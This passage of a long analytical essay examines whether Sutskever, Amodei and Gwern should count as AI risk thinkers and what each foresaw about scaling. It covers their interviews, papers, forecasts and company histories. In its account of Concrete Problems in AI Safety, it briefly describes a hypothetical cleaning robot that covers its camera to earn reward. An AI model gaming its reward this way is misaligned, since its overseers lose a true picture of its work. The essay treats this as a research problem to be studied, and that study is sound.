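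Sutskever thought the age of scaling was ending, partly because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, would eventually run out of data. He also doubted that 100 times the scale would transform everything, though he expected it to make a difference.

His main reason was that AI models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with no one scoring each attempt. He thought some unknown principle of learning explained the difference, and said he had ideas about it but could not discuss them. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

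Sutskever soon softened this claim. According to a November 28 update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The rapid progress of 2026 fits this clarification better than it fits "peter out", but it doesn't show what scale alone would have achieved, because companies were also improving their methods.

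Sutskever's 2025 remarks don't make his earlier predictions less accurate, since large networks did keep improving with more data and compute. But the remarks do make it harder to cite him in support of the strong scaling hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to him in 2020. If Gwern was right about his views, Sutskever either abandoned a correct belief or was too optimistic in 2020, depending on whether the strong hypothesis is true. But he may never have held the hypothesis in that strong a form. His public statements before GPT-3 were mostly about what large networks could do with enough data, and left open whether AGI would need new ideas. His present view is closer to the weak hypothesis, which Legg has held since 2009.

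He is now making another scaling bet. In 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which aims to build safe AI that is far more capable than people. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia will give SSI about ten times as much compute. Sutskever explained, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up."

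The deal fits his statement eight months earlier that a moderate amount of compute is enough to prove an idea and that much more helps build the best system. But he has not said publicly what his idea is. By July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a product might be close. Until outsiders can examine the method, the bet is evidence only that Sutskever and his investors are confident.

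### When he began to warn about AI

Sutskever's known warnings about AI all came after AlexNet and the translation paper. The earliest clear one is in OpenAI's launch announcement of December 11, 2015, which he signed with co-founder Greg Brockman. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly. They were warning of very serious harm, but they gave it one sentence and did not explain how it would happen.

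An email he wrote three weeks later, on January 2, 2016, is more specific. He was responding to an article on the danger of openly sharing AI research, which described a scenario where safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and an AI's abilities might suddenly take off. If OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could then build an unsafe system. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The email shows that he took the scenario seriously enough to plan around it, but it only became public in March 2024, when OpenAI released it during its legal fight with Elon Musk.

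That litigation also made public a September 2017 email in which Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They worried that Musk might end up with absolute control of the technology. This is a fear of what a person might do with AGI, and it doesn't depend on an AI escaping control.

Sutskever described that other danger in public in *iHuman*, a 2019 documentary. He compared how an autonomous AGI might treat people to how people treat animals. He said people don't hate animals, but don't ask their permission before building a road between two cities. He thought AGI would treat people the same way by default. The film came out about six months before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

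His warnings became much more prominent in 2023. In May he signed the same statement on extinction risk as Hinton and Bengio. In July he and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. They wrote that such AI could lead to human extinction. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever founded SSI the next month.

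Sutskever's part in briefly removing Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 probably doesn't belong on this list, because he gave a reason other than AI risk when he testified in the Musk case. He confirmed that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Helen Toner, another board member at the time, testified that the problems were Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, as Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports. People who fear AGI have good reason to want an honest person in charge of building it, but any company's board could dismiss an executive for lying, whatever its members think about AI risk.

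In 2025 Sutskever told Patel that "the whole problem is the power". He said people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal. He proposed building AI that cares about all sentient life. He also thought limiting the power of the strongest systems would help, though he was unsure how to do it. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so an AI with this goal might not protect human interests. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion.

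### Which group Sutskever belongs to

Whether Sutskever counts as an AI risk thinker depends on the date as well as the rule.

| Rule | AlexNet, 2012 | OpenAI's founding, 2015 | GPT-3, 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No evidence | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | No | Borderline | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| Strict affiliation | No | No | No | No |
| Self-description | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear | Yes |
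| Recognition | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear | Yes |
| Origin | No | No | No | No |

The publication rule makes the most important difference. Sutskever fails it at the time of AlexNet but passes it by the time of GPT-3, if a few sentences in a documentary are enough. If the rule required a long written argument, he would not pass until 2023. A looser affiliation rule would also change that row. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but counting everyone whose employer took the money would include many engineers with no interest in AI risk. The 2026 entries for self-description and recognition rest mainly on SSI, since a person who names a company Safe Superintelligence is openly identifying with the problem.

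Sutskever's early work clearly belongs to machine learning. He learned the field from Hinton, got his confidence from a new training method, and published at the usual conferences. The views of Hinton's laboratory were unfashionable, so his success is weak evidence of what most researchers expected. But the field trained him and provided the tools and the competition that made AlexNet famous.

The best counterargument is that OpenAI was founded in response to the danger of AI. Musk, one of its main early funders, had been warning about AI since 2014, and Sutskever left a good position at Google to join. The 2015 announcement and the email that followed make it hard to believe he was indifferent to the risks. Still, the announcement was mostly about the benefits of AI, and an ambitious researcher could have joined simply to build AGI. Founding OpenAI also doesn't make AlexNet a success for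 people who worried about AI, because Sutskever had built it three years earlier.

Credit for the GPT models is harder to assign. By the time of GPT-3, Sutskever was a leading machine learning researcher who had also warned in public about AGI, so both machine learning researchers and AI risk thinkers have a claim to that success. From 2015 on, he fits best among the AGI builders. Fear of AGI may have helped the bet on scaling, since it was one of Musk's reasons for funding OpenAI. But Sutskever already believed that large networks would work, and his account of how he reached that belief doesn't involve thinking about danger.

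## Dario Amodei's scaling research and safety work

Sutskever believed in large neural networks years before his known warnings about AI. Dario Amodei's interests in scaling and safety are much harder to separate in time. He saw the effects of scale at Baidu, published on safety soon afterwards, and then worked on both at OpenAI.

| Year | Scaling | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Speech recognition at Baidu | No known work |
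| 2016 | No known work | A paper on practical safety problems; a safety job at OpenAI |
| 2017 | The "Big Blob of Compute" document, by his own dating | Training AI with human feedback |
| 2018 | A study of the growth in compute | Papers on supervising AI whose work people can't easily check |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 for fear of misuse |
| 2020 | The scaling-law paper and GPT-3 | Departure from OpenAI, partly over safety |
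| 2021 | Anthropic's first work on large language models | Anthropic's first work on controlling and understanding them |

### From the retina to speech recognition

Amodei came to AI from biology. Big Technology (2025) reports that he switched from theoretical physics to biology at Princeton after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. He studied the retina and co-invented a better sensor for recording its signals. After finishing his doctorate in 2011, he moved to Stanford to look for proteins that reveal spreading cancer. The biology seemed to him too complicated for people to work out unaided, and he began to think that AI might do the work of thousands of researchers.

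Gwern places Amodei too early by listing him among the people who could have predicted the 2010s in 2010. Amodei was still a graduate student that year, recording signals from retinas. In his interview with Patel, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he says that by 2005 he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's writing but thought AI looked far away. AlexNet changed his mind in 2012, and he formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017.

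Gwern may have meant only that all five people believed in scaling at some point in the decade, while most researchers did not. When a reader quoted the passage on Latent Space, the sentence ended with a question mark after Amodei's name, which may have been a hedge or a slip. If the list is about 2010, it should contain Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Legg, and Legg is the only one known to have warned of an AI catastrophe by then.

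Amodei joined Baidu in November 2014. Its AI group, led by Andrew Ng, had a budget of $100 million and wanted to build the best speech recogniser it could. Amodei had no background in machine learning, but Greg Diamos, a member of the team, was impressed by his code and argued for hiring him. Amodei told Patel that he tried the simplest experiments, such as adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and kept seeing the same steady gains. He called this beginner's luck. He only had to make the system work, without the pressure young academics face to invent something that looks clever and new.

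The results appeared in *Deep Speech 2* (December 2015), which Amodei wrote with a large team. The error rate fell by about 40% each time the training data grew tenfold. That is a power law with an exponent of about −0.22 (log₁₀ 0.6), well within the range that Baidu researchers later measured across four fields. Amodei says Baidu's scaling research grew out of the speech work.

*Deep Speech 2* is the earliest dated evidence that Amodei had noticed the pattern. But he told Patel that he first assumed it held only for speech or a narrow class of models. He began to think it was general shortly before OpenAI started, when he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn". Over the next two years, Amodei saw similar patterns in robotics and in the video game Dota.

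### *Concrete Problems* and "AI and Compute"

Amodei turned down a place on OpenAI's founding team and went to Google. During his ten months there, he began to worry about the harm that rapidly improving AI could do. He wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others. *Concrete Problems* describes five ways a machine learning system might cause an accident.

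"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking things, or cover its camera so that it sees no mess and earns its reward. Its owner can't check every action, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional feedback. It also has to try new things without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, and to recognise that habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Machine learning researchers could test solutions to all five problems on the systems they already had.

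That practicality helped make safety a respectable research subject. But Amodei and his co-authors deliberately avoided arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe, which would have made them AI risk thinkers under the publication rule. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal. The paper still shows that Amodei was seriously interested in safety by 2016.

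Amodei joined OpenAI later that year to work on safety. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In 2018 he co-wrote papers on two methods for tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, answers them with help from copies of an AI, and uses the combined answer to train the AI further.

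In May 2018, Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute" on OpenAI's blog. They estimated how much computation was used to train well-known AI systems and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. They based a safety recommendation on this trend, saying that as long as it continued, it was worth preparing for systems far beyond existing abilities.

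Amodei and Hernandez were right to draw attention to compute, but their trend was much too steep as a guide to the next two years. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, reports that the trend held steady and that GPT-3 reached the predicted range of thousands of petaflop/s-days. However, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had already reached that range in October 2017. Gwern cites an OpenAI estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, about half of GPT-3's 3,640. Doubling every 3.4 months from then until May 2020 would have multiplied the largest run by about 550, to a million petaflop/s-days, far above what GPT-3 used. Based on Gwern's estimate of GPT-3's cost, a run that size would have cost more than a billion dollars.

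### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei's main claim to early foresight is a document he calls "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it most fully to Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026). Its argument, he said, was that clever new techniques matter very little compared with a few basic ingredients. He thought he had listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute;
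2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range of material;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep driving improvement as the system grows, such as predicting text or winning a game;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable during training.

The last two ingredients are included because a large network can fail for purely numerical reasons. Sutskever had run into the same problem with badly chosen starting weights. Amodei compared a well-conditioned network to a smoothly flowing liquid.

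The document covered robotics and game-playing as well as language, and is close to the strong scaling hypothesis. It was less extreme than its name suggests, since its requirements also included broad data and a suitable objective. Amodei has acknowledged that design can matter. In 2023 he told Patel that older types of network, which struggle to use information from much earlier in a text, would have improved with scale at a different rate from transformers. It is therefore unclear which inventions are necessary and which are merely clever.

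The date is uncertain too. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, then said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document. Slides from Hot Chips (2024), a computer chip conference, date GPT-1 to June 2018.

Amodei may have been thinking of GPT-1's development inside OpenAI, since elsewhere in the interview he dated Alec Radford's work on it to 2017. That work can't have started much before June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design it used. Amodei also said that *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton with a similar argument, came out "a couple years later". It appeared in March 2019, which fits 2017 better than the summer of 2018. He may instead have confused GPT-1 with the network that Radford and Sutskever trained on Amazon reviews in 2017. Gwern made that mistake in 2020, crediting GPT-1 with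 the earlier network's "sentiment neuron".

Amodei has been imprecise about other dates. He told the investment firm a16z that he started to see results from AlexNet near the end of graduate school, but he had finished the year before AlexNet appeared. He probably wrote the document between mid-2017 and the second half of 2018.

It came well before GPT-3 on either date, but the date affects how original it was. In mid-2017, Amodei would have been ahead of both GPT-1 and the Baidu study of December 2017. By the summer of 2018, Baidu's curves were public, and OpenAI was telling readers that more compute and data could improve GPT-1.

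### Credit for an unpublished document

Amodei does not appear to have published the text. He told Patel in 2023 that he had shown it to only a few people, and some other documents to almost nobody. He was partly inspired by Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and tried to keep the idea secret. Cory Weinberg writes in The Information that Amodei wrote early OpenAI memos on computers disconnected from the internet so that nobody could hack them remotely.

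The secrecy makes it more believable that he took the idea seriously, but it also means the document fails the tests for credit. It had a very small audience, its date could be off by a year, and its wording is known mainly from what Amodei said years later, when he knew which ingredients had turned out to matter. Szilard at least left a dated record by patenting some of his work and giving it to the British Admiralty. Amodei could settle much of the question by releasing the original file, and colleagues who read it could confirm when they read it.

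The same caution applies to his memories of 2019. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he recalled predicting that within five years language models would earn billions of dollars, help people program and converse like human beings. He also said that his group had measured trends in models costing $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and had expected the trends to continue at costs of up to $10 billion. These would be excellent forecasts if a record from 2019 confirmed that he and his group made them.

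Amodei's public record from before GPT-3 is good enough that nobody has to rely on his memory. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," the January 2020 paper on which he is the last of ten authors, gave a formula that closely predicted GPT-3's loss. He shares the credit with Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their other co-authors.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the exponential progress of AI had "a decade-long track record supporting it", according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). That record would begin at about the time of *Deep Speech 2*. The trend is older than his public forecasts of it, and he was less confident early on than the quote may suggest. He told Patel in 2026 that when he saw the scaling in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would lead where he hoped. He claimed then only that this was much more likely than other people believed.

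Amodei also underestimated scaling just after the success of GPT-3. The model seemed to him to have grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether reinforcement learning would now be a better use of effort than making models larger. In 2023 he told Patel that he "was not prescient" about how much further there was to go.

At the 2025 event, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Eleven months later he told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He had not limited the forecast to particular companies, so a listener could fairly have taken it to cover the whole industry, and on that reading he was too early.

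### GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its compute for GPT-3, according to Big Technology. This was a bold bet on scaling, since he had recently put its odds at about even. Amodei told a16z that his confidence in scaling came from GPT-2 in 2019. He remembered giving the model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued using a crude version of a statistical method nobody had taught it.

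The safety record from these years is thinner, but it has some substance. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, in an announcement Amodei co-wrote, it held back the full model because of concerns about misuse. Patel later suggested to Amodei that the fear now looked laughable. Amodei replied that OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and had wanted to establish a habit of caution while nobody knew what was dangerous. The concern was about people abusing a text generator, so it is little evidence of whether he expected a catastrophe.

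In December 2020 Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Olah and several others, and they started Anthropic. He said in 2025 that they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take seriously enough the need to build the technology properly. There were also disagreements over personnel, the release of models and whether the leaders were honest. Some people at OpenAI thought he was using safety to gain control of the company. Anthropic's plan combined his interests in scaling and safety. It would build leading language models, adopt safe practices, and put pressure on competitors to adopt them too.

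### Ties to effective altruism

Amodei had closer ties to the AI risk community than Legg or Sutskever. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, he lived in a group house with Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends effective charities, and went on to lead Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. One day in early 2016, the two men were at the house with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, debating the right way to build a technology that all three already thought might change everyone's life.

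Amodei was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which disclosed this when it announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI. That year he discussed his work with Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. Buck Shlegeris, whom Matthews praises for seeing AI's importance early, co-authored the 2018 paper on amplification.

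The ties continued after he left OpenAI. Big Technology writes that Anthropic and the effective altruism movement were close in the company's early days, when several of its investors came from the movement. One was Sam Bankman-Fried, who reportedly invested $500 million of FTX's money. Amodei says he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares.

An investment or a shared house would not satisfy a strict affiliation rule, since people choose investors and housemates for many reasons. Amodei probably still qualified as a member by 2017, three years before GPT-3, because he had an advisory role at one of the community's main funders and years of regular contact with the community.

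### "Doomerism" and the calls to slow down

Amodei resents being called a "doomer" who wants to hold AI back. He told Big Technology that his father died of an illness that was about 50% fatal at the time and became 95% curable within four years, so he understands the harm delay can do. Yet The Information reports that he has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25%. That is higher than the 20% chance of existential catastrophe that the "concerned" group gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, although "really, really badly" could include lesser disasters.

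He objects mostly to the arguments and tone of earlier warnings about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei (2026) criticizes people who "used off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. He argues that they helped cause a political backlash. He also rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, partly because he thinks it assumes an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal.

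In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this description of the pessimists' position a straw man and says that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference. Writers use the example of a machine whose only goal is paperclips because it is easy to explain, but one with a hundred goals would also find power useful. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on powerful economic interests.

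Zvi is right about the argument, because power can help with almost any set of goals. Whether real AI systems will pursue their goals consistently enough to seize power is a separate part of the dispute. Amodei accepts a weaker version of the danger, writing that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability are together a plausible recipe for existential danger. This makes him an AI risk thinker by any reasonable publication rule in 2026, even though he dislikes the way many others in that group talk.

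His policy views moved closer to theirs during the year. Zvi complained in response to the January essay that Amodei remained committed to racing and had ruled out doing much to slow it. Amodei explained in a later essay that Anthropic had first supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, because understanding the risks better would help lawmakers target the worst ones more precisely. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown. He still opposes a general pause, but his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that government should be able to block risky training, and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

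These proposals show that his concern has practical consequences, but they came six years after GPT-3, so they can't help establish whether he was an AI risk thinker when he worked on it.

### Whether safety or scaling came first

In Amodei's own account, scaling mostly came before safety. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that his group recognised the power of scaling in 2019 and 2020, and that their "second realization" was how carefully they had to build something so significant. Clark similarly told Big Technology that Amodei assumed the technology would work, and that anyone who assumes that will worry about its safety.

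The second realisation can hardly have been Amodei's first serious thought about safety, because he had already written about the subject in *Concrete Problems*, which came out in 2016, before the Big Blob document and well before the scaling laws. He had also read Yudkowsky by 2005, and Legg remembers discussing AGI safety with him on and off over the years.

Most likely, Amodei encountered the idea of dangerous AI early but did not act on it while AI seemed remote, then started to work on safety after the speech experiments showed him that neural networks were improving steadily. When the same pattern appeared in language models, he became more worried. This fits what he told Patel in 2023, that he didn't need elaborate theories about an AI's goals to be worried, because people were building powerful systems that could destroy humanity, and people were bad at controlling them.

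Concern about safety may still have contributed to the scaling work. Amodei told Patel that the quality of the models limited experiments with debate, since two systems have to argue coherently before a person can judge between them. Safety researchers therefore had their own reason to want larger language models, and he described scaling and safety as two snakes coiled around each other. But his belief that larger models would work came from speech recognition, so it fails the origin rule even if safety was one of his reasons for building GPT-3.

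Henryaj and Gwern are each partly right about Amodei. He was close to effective altruism before GPT-3, as henryaj says, but the scaling laws also built on work by Baidu researchers who were trying to improve products. Gwern is right to treat him as a machine learning researcher with unfashionable views, though that description does not fit him in 2010. By 2020 he belonged to both groups, and each can fairly claim his contribution to GPT-3.

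Whether he was also an AI risk thinker in 2020 depends on how much of a public warning the rule requires. In his papers from before GPT-3, he discussed accidents and supervision but did not argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Wiblin interview is the best candidate for an earlier warning. He clearly met the rule in 2023, when he signed the statement on extinction risk and told the US Senate that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks within two or three years.

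## Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen is the easiest of the four to classify as an AI risk thinker. Unlike Legg, Sutskever and Amodei, Gwern has never held a post in machine learning, and once worked for the organisation at the centre of the AI risk community. What Gwern foresaw is harder to judge, because Gwern wrote the 2020 essay on scaling in response to GPT-3 and admits in it to having been wrong about scaling for years.

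### Ties to the AI risk community

Gwern's page *About Gwern* lists work for the Singularity Institute in 2012 and 2013, GiveWell in 2017, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit from the same circle that teaches people to reason better, in 2012. One of Gwern's first jobs for the Institute was to find citations for "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on what could happen if AI began to improve itself. Muehlhauser ran the Institute and posted on LessWrong as lukeprog. By December 2011, Gwern had already commented there on his post *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011).

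These ties were enough to satisfy a strict affiliation rule by 2013, seven years before the essay. Gwern stayed involved with the community afterwards, visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in 2015 and discussing GPT-3 on LessWrong in 2020. Gwern also lists disagreements with the community, but they concern other subjects. For example, Gwern doubts that studying cognitive biases helps people in ordinary life.

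Gwern had also argued publicly about the danger of AI. The essays tagged "AI safety" on Gwern's website include *Complexity No Bar to AI* (2014), a reply to people who think the limits of computation rule out a dangerously capable AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argues that AIs built only to give advice will lose out to AIs that act on their own. Gwern often revises pages for years, so these dates don't show when each sentence was written, but the essays are good evidence that Gwern was an AI risk thinker before GPT-3.

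Gwern's list of past employers and clients includes Wired magazine and the FBI but no AI laboratory or university department. In the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* of August 2024, Gwern recalls dropping out of computer science because the Java courses were "excruciatingly boring and painful". Gwern trained neural networks as a hobby, and in 2018 finished building a computer with two graphics cards, the same number that AlexNet used. One project generated anime-style faces. A hobbyist's opinions are weak evidence of what professional researchers expected, so Gwern's record doesn't count as part of mainstream machine learning's record.

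### How Gwern came to believe in scaling

Gwern first read the case for scaling in the mid-2000s, in the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil, and did not believe it. They argued that once computers matched the brain's computing power, somebody would find the right algorithms. This seemed like magical thinking to Gwern, who assumed that good algorithms were the hard part. Gwern told Patel that back then, human-level AI seemed likely to arrive well after 2050.

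Gwern followed Legg's blog out of an interest in LessWrong and AI risk, and so knew what the believers predicted. After AlexNet, Gwern kept reading new papers and noticing that models and datasets were growing and that neural networks could do more. No single result was decisive, but by Gwern's account the expected date of AGI moved about two years earlier each year. In 2024 Gwern was using 2028 for planning, which would put the 2012 estimate at about 2052, consistent with the earlier "well after 2050".

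The best dated evidence of the change is *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a 2019 newsletter. By then Gwern thought deep learning had a nontrivial chance of reaching human-level abilities if its designs improved further and reinforcement learning was added. Gwern also asks in the draft why "I and everyone else" had been wrong to ignore connectionism. Gwern therefore took scaling seriously before GPT-3, but several years after AlexNet and without much confidence.

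That confidence wavered when projects that had mastered Go and Dota led to little outside games, and Gwern suspected that expectations had run too far ahead. Then several large language models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, seemed to show that the gains from size were shrinking. Gwern expected the next big model to have about 100 billion parameters and thought it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its performance still followed the scaling curve.

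Gwern admits in the essay that GPT-3's continued gains surprised him. Of the people who had believed in scaling all along, he writes, "I was wrong and they were right."

### The essay's argument

Gwern begins with how little OpenAI had changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3 apart from size. GPT-3 was 117 times as large, but its design was two years old, its training was simple, and Gwern thought OpenAI had built it badly in several ways. If such a crude system improved as much as the curves predicted, the obvious explanation was its size.

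Nobody had designed GPT-3 to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but it could. Gwern calls this ability meta-learning, or learning to learn, and quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, who said "it's something that just happens" about a similar effect his team had seen in systems that had a memory and trained on a series of related tasks.

Gwern's explanation is that neural networks learn whatever most easily reduces their loss. If a network sees only a few addition problems, the easiest way is to memorise the answers. But the web contains far more sums than a network can store. As the examples accumulate, a table of answers takes up more room, until a general method of addition becomes the simpler way to predict the text. The network needs enough parameters to hold the general method and enough data for memorising to fail.

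Gwern's most ambitious claim in the essay is that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. He illustrates this with the number of bits a model needs to predict each character, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A program that guesses at random among the 256 possible values of a byte needs log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning to spell and to associate words takes it below 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences a model writes start to make sense. People need about 0.7 bits. The figures for models are rough and come from watching small networks train, and Gwern doesn't present them as measurements of GPT-3.

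The remaining errors are rare but hard to remove. In one of Gwern's examples, a woman called Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character. Forgetting that someone in a story has died adds even less on average, because it seldom matters. A model therefore learns much of what people think of as understanding during the last small reductions in loss. Gwern asks how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it could predict every text as well as a person can.

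Larger models should therefore be more capable. GPT-3's scaling curve had not flattened, its training was cheap compared with large scientific projects, and there was plenty left for a bigger model to learn.

Gwern also gives reasons why text prediction, like AIXI, might have produced intelligence only in theory. A model might need more text than exists, use all its capacity on trivial facts, or stop improving because of a flaw in its design. Gwern had never found the theoretical argument convincing but accepted it because GPT-3 worked. GPT-3's success was a good reason to expect the next model to be better, but weaker evidence that scale alone would lead to human-level prediction.

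Even on LessWrong, people disagreed about this. A post there, *larger language models may disappoint you*, restates the enthusiasts' argument and names Gwern among its proponents, but predicts instead that larger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little will come of their abstract reasoning. Gwern was right, but the critic wrote for the same forum, so Gwern's view can't represent the whole community's.

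### Predictions about what would follow GPT-3

The argument explains a result Gwern had already seen, so it can't count as a forecast of GPT-3. Gwern criticises AI experts for avoiding numerical predictions and asks those who still dismiss AGI whether they had made written predictions of abilities like GPT-3's, but Gwern had not made any either. Gwern answers "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn. The essay does give a loss of about 1.24 for the next model, with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, but Gwern got that number by putting a larger compute value into OpenAI's formula.

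Gwern also predicted what would happen after GPT-3, and those predictions can be checked against later events. Gwern made them over several months, because he was still adding to the essay in December 2020.

Gwern's best prediction was that scaling would continue. He expected later models to be 100 to 1,000 times as large, and thought that models with trillions of parameters would be both useful and affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each. Companies kept scaling, but the number of parameters turned out to be a poor measure of it. In 2022, researchers revised the balance between model size and data, which Weng (2026) reviews in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Companies then spent more of their compute on data. Most models with over a trillion parameters are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. Gwern had written that such models were not comparable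 to GPT-3.

Gwern also guessed from the graphs that many benchmarks would fall by the time models had 10 trillion parameters. Several fell much sooner. According to *Language models surprised us*, superforecasters expected the best model in June 2022 to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored 50%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on another benchmark, on which an expert would score about 89.8%. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a more systematic attempt to extend the curves, had concluded that the next hundredfold increase in compute was unlikely to be enough to beat many of the benchmarks it covered. Gwern was right about the direction but gave no dates and didn't say what score a model would need for a benchmark to count as fallen.

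The essay's worst prediction was about rival companies, and it failed in less than two years. Gwern thought Google and DeepMind lacked the conviction to copy GPT-3 and were "too hidebound" to try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. But in a follow-up essay in May 2022, Gwern reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that both Google and DeepMind were prioritising scaling.

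Gwern also thought GPT-3 unlikely to start an arms race. That was true until ChatGPT started one at the end of 2022. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Gwern had imagined the race quite accurately, asking whether people would soon be talking casually about models a hundred times larger, trained on video and photographs as well as text, at the core of agents that could do thousands of tasks, including coding. The answer in a note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

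Both mistakes were about people. Gwern took the experts' scorn for scaling as a sign that they would never change their minds, even though the same essay describes Gwern's own change of mind.

### The extrapolation to human level

In a footnote, Gwern uses the scaling law to estimate when a model might predict text as well as a person. GPT-3's loss was about 1.73, and Gwern guesses that a person's would be half that, or about 0.86. The compute required is the solution of 2.57 × C^(−0.048) = 0.86:

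C = (2.57 / 0.86)^(1/0.048) ≈ 8.0 × 10⁹ petaflop/s-days

This is about 2.2 million times GPT-3's 3,640, or about 21 doublings (2²¹ is roughly 2.1 million), which Gwern rounds up to 22. At the rate Amodei and Hernandez had reported, one doubling every 3.4 months, 22 doublings would take a little over six years. Gwern gives the date as 2027.

Gwern did not offer the 2027 date as a serious forecast. The calculation begins "If we irresponsibly extrapolate", and Gwern remarks that predictions like this are a good reason to think the trend in compute must soon break. Quoting only 2027 is also selective, because the same footnote includes another rough calculation that gives a much later date. Buying that much compute would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, it would fall to about $1 billion in 2038.

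The estimate of human performance is the weakest part. Gwern found no measurements of how well people predict the relevant text and had to judge from other tests. On LAMBADA, GPT-3's perplexity (e^L for a loss of L) was 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with a few. OpenAI had estimated human perplexity at 1 to 2 without giving a source. By that estimate, GPT-3 had already reached human level on this test when given a few examples.

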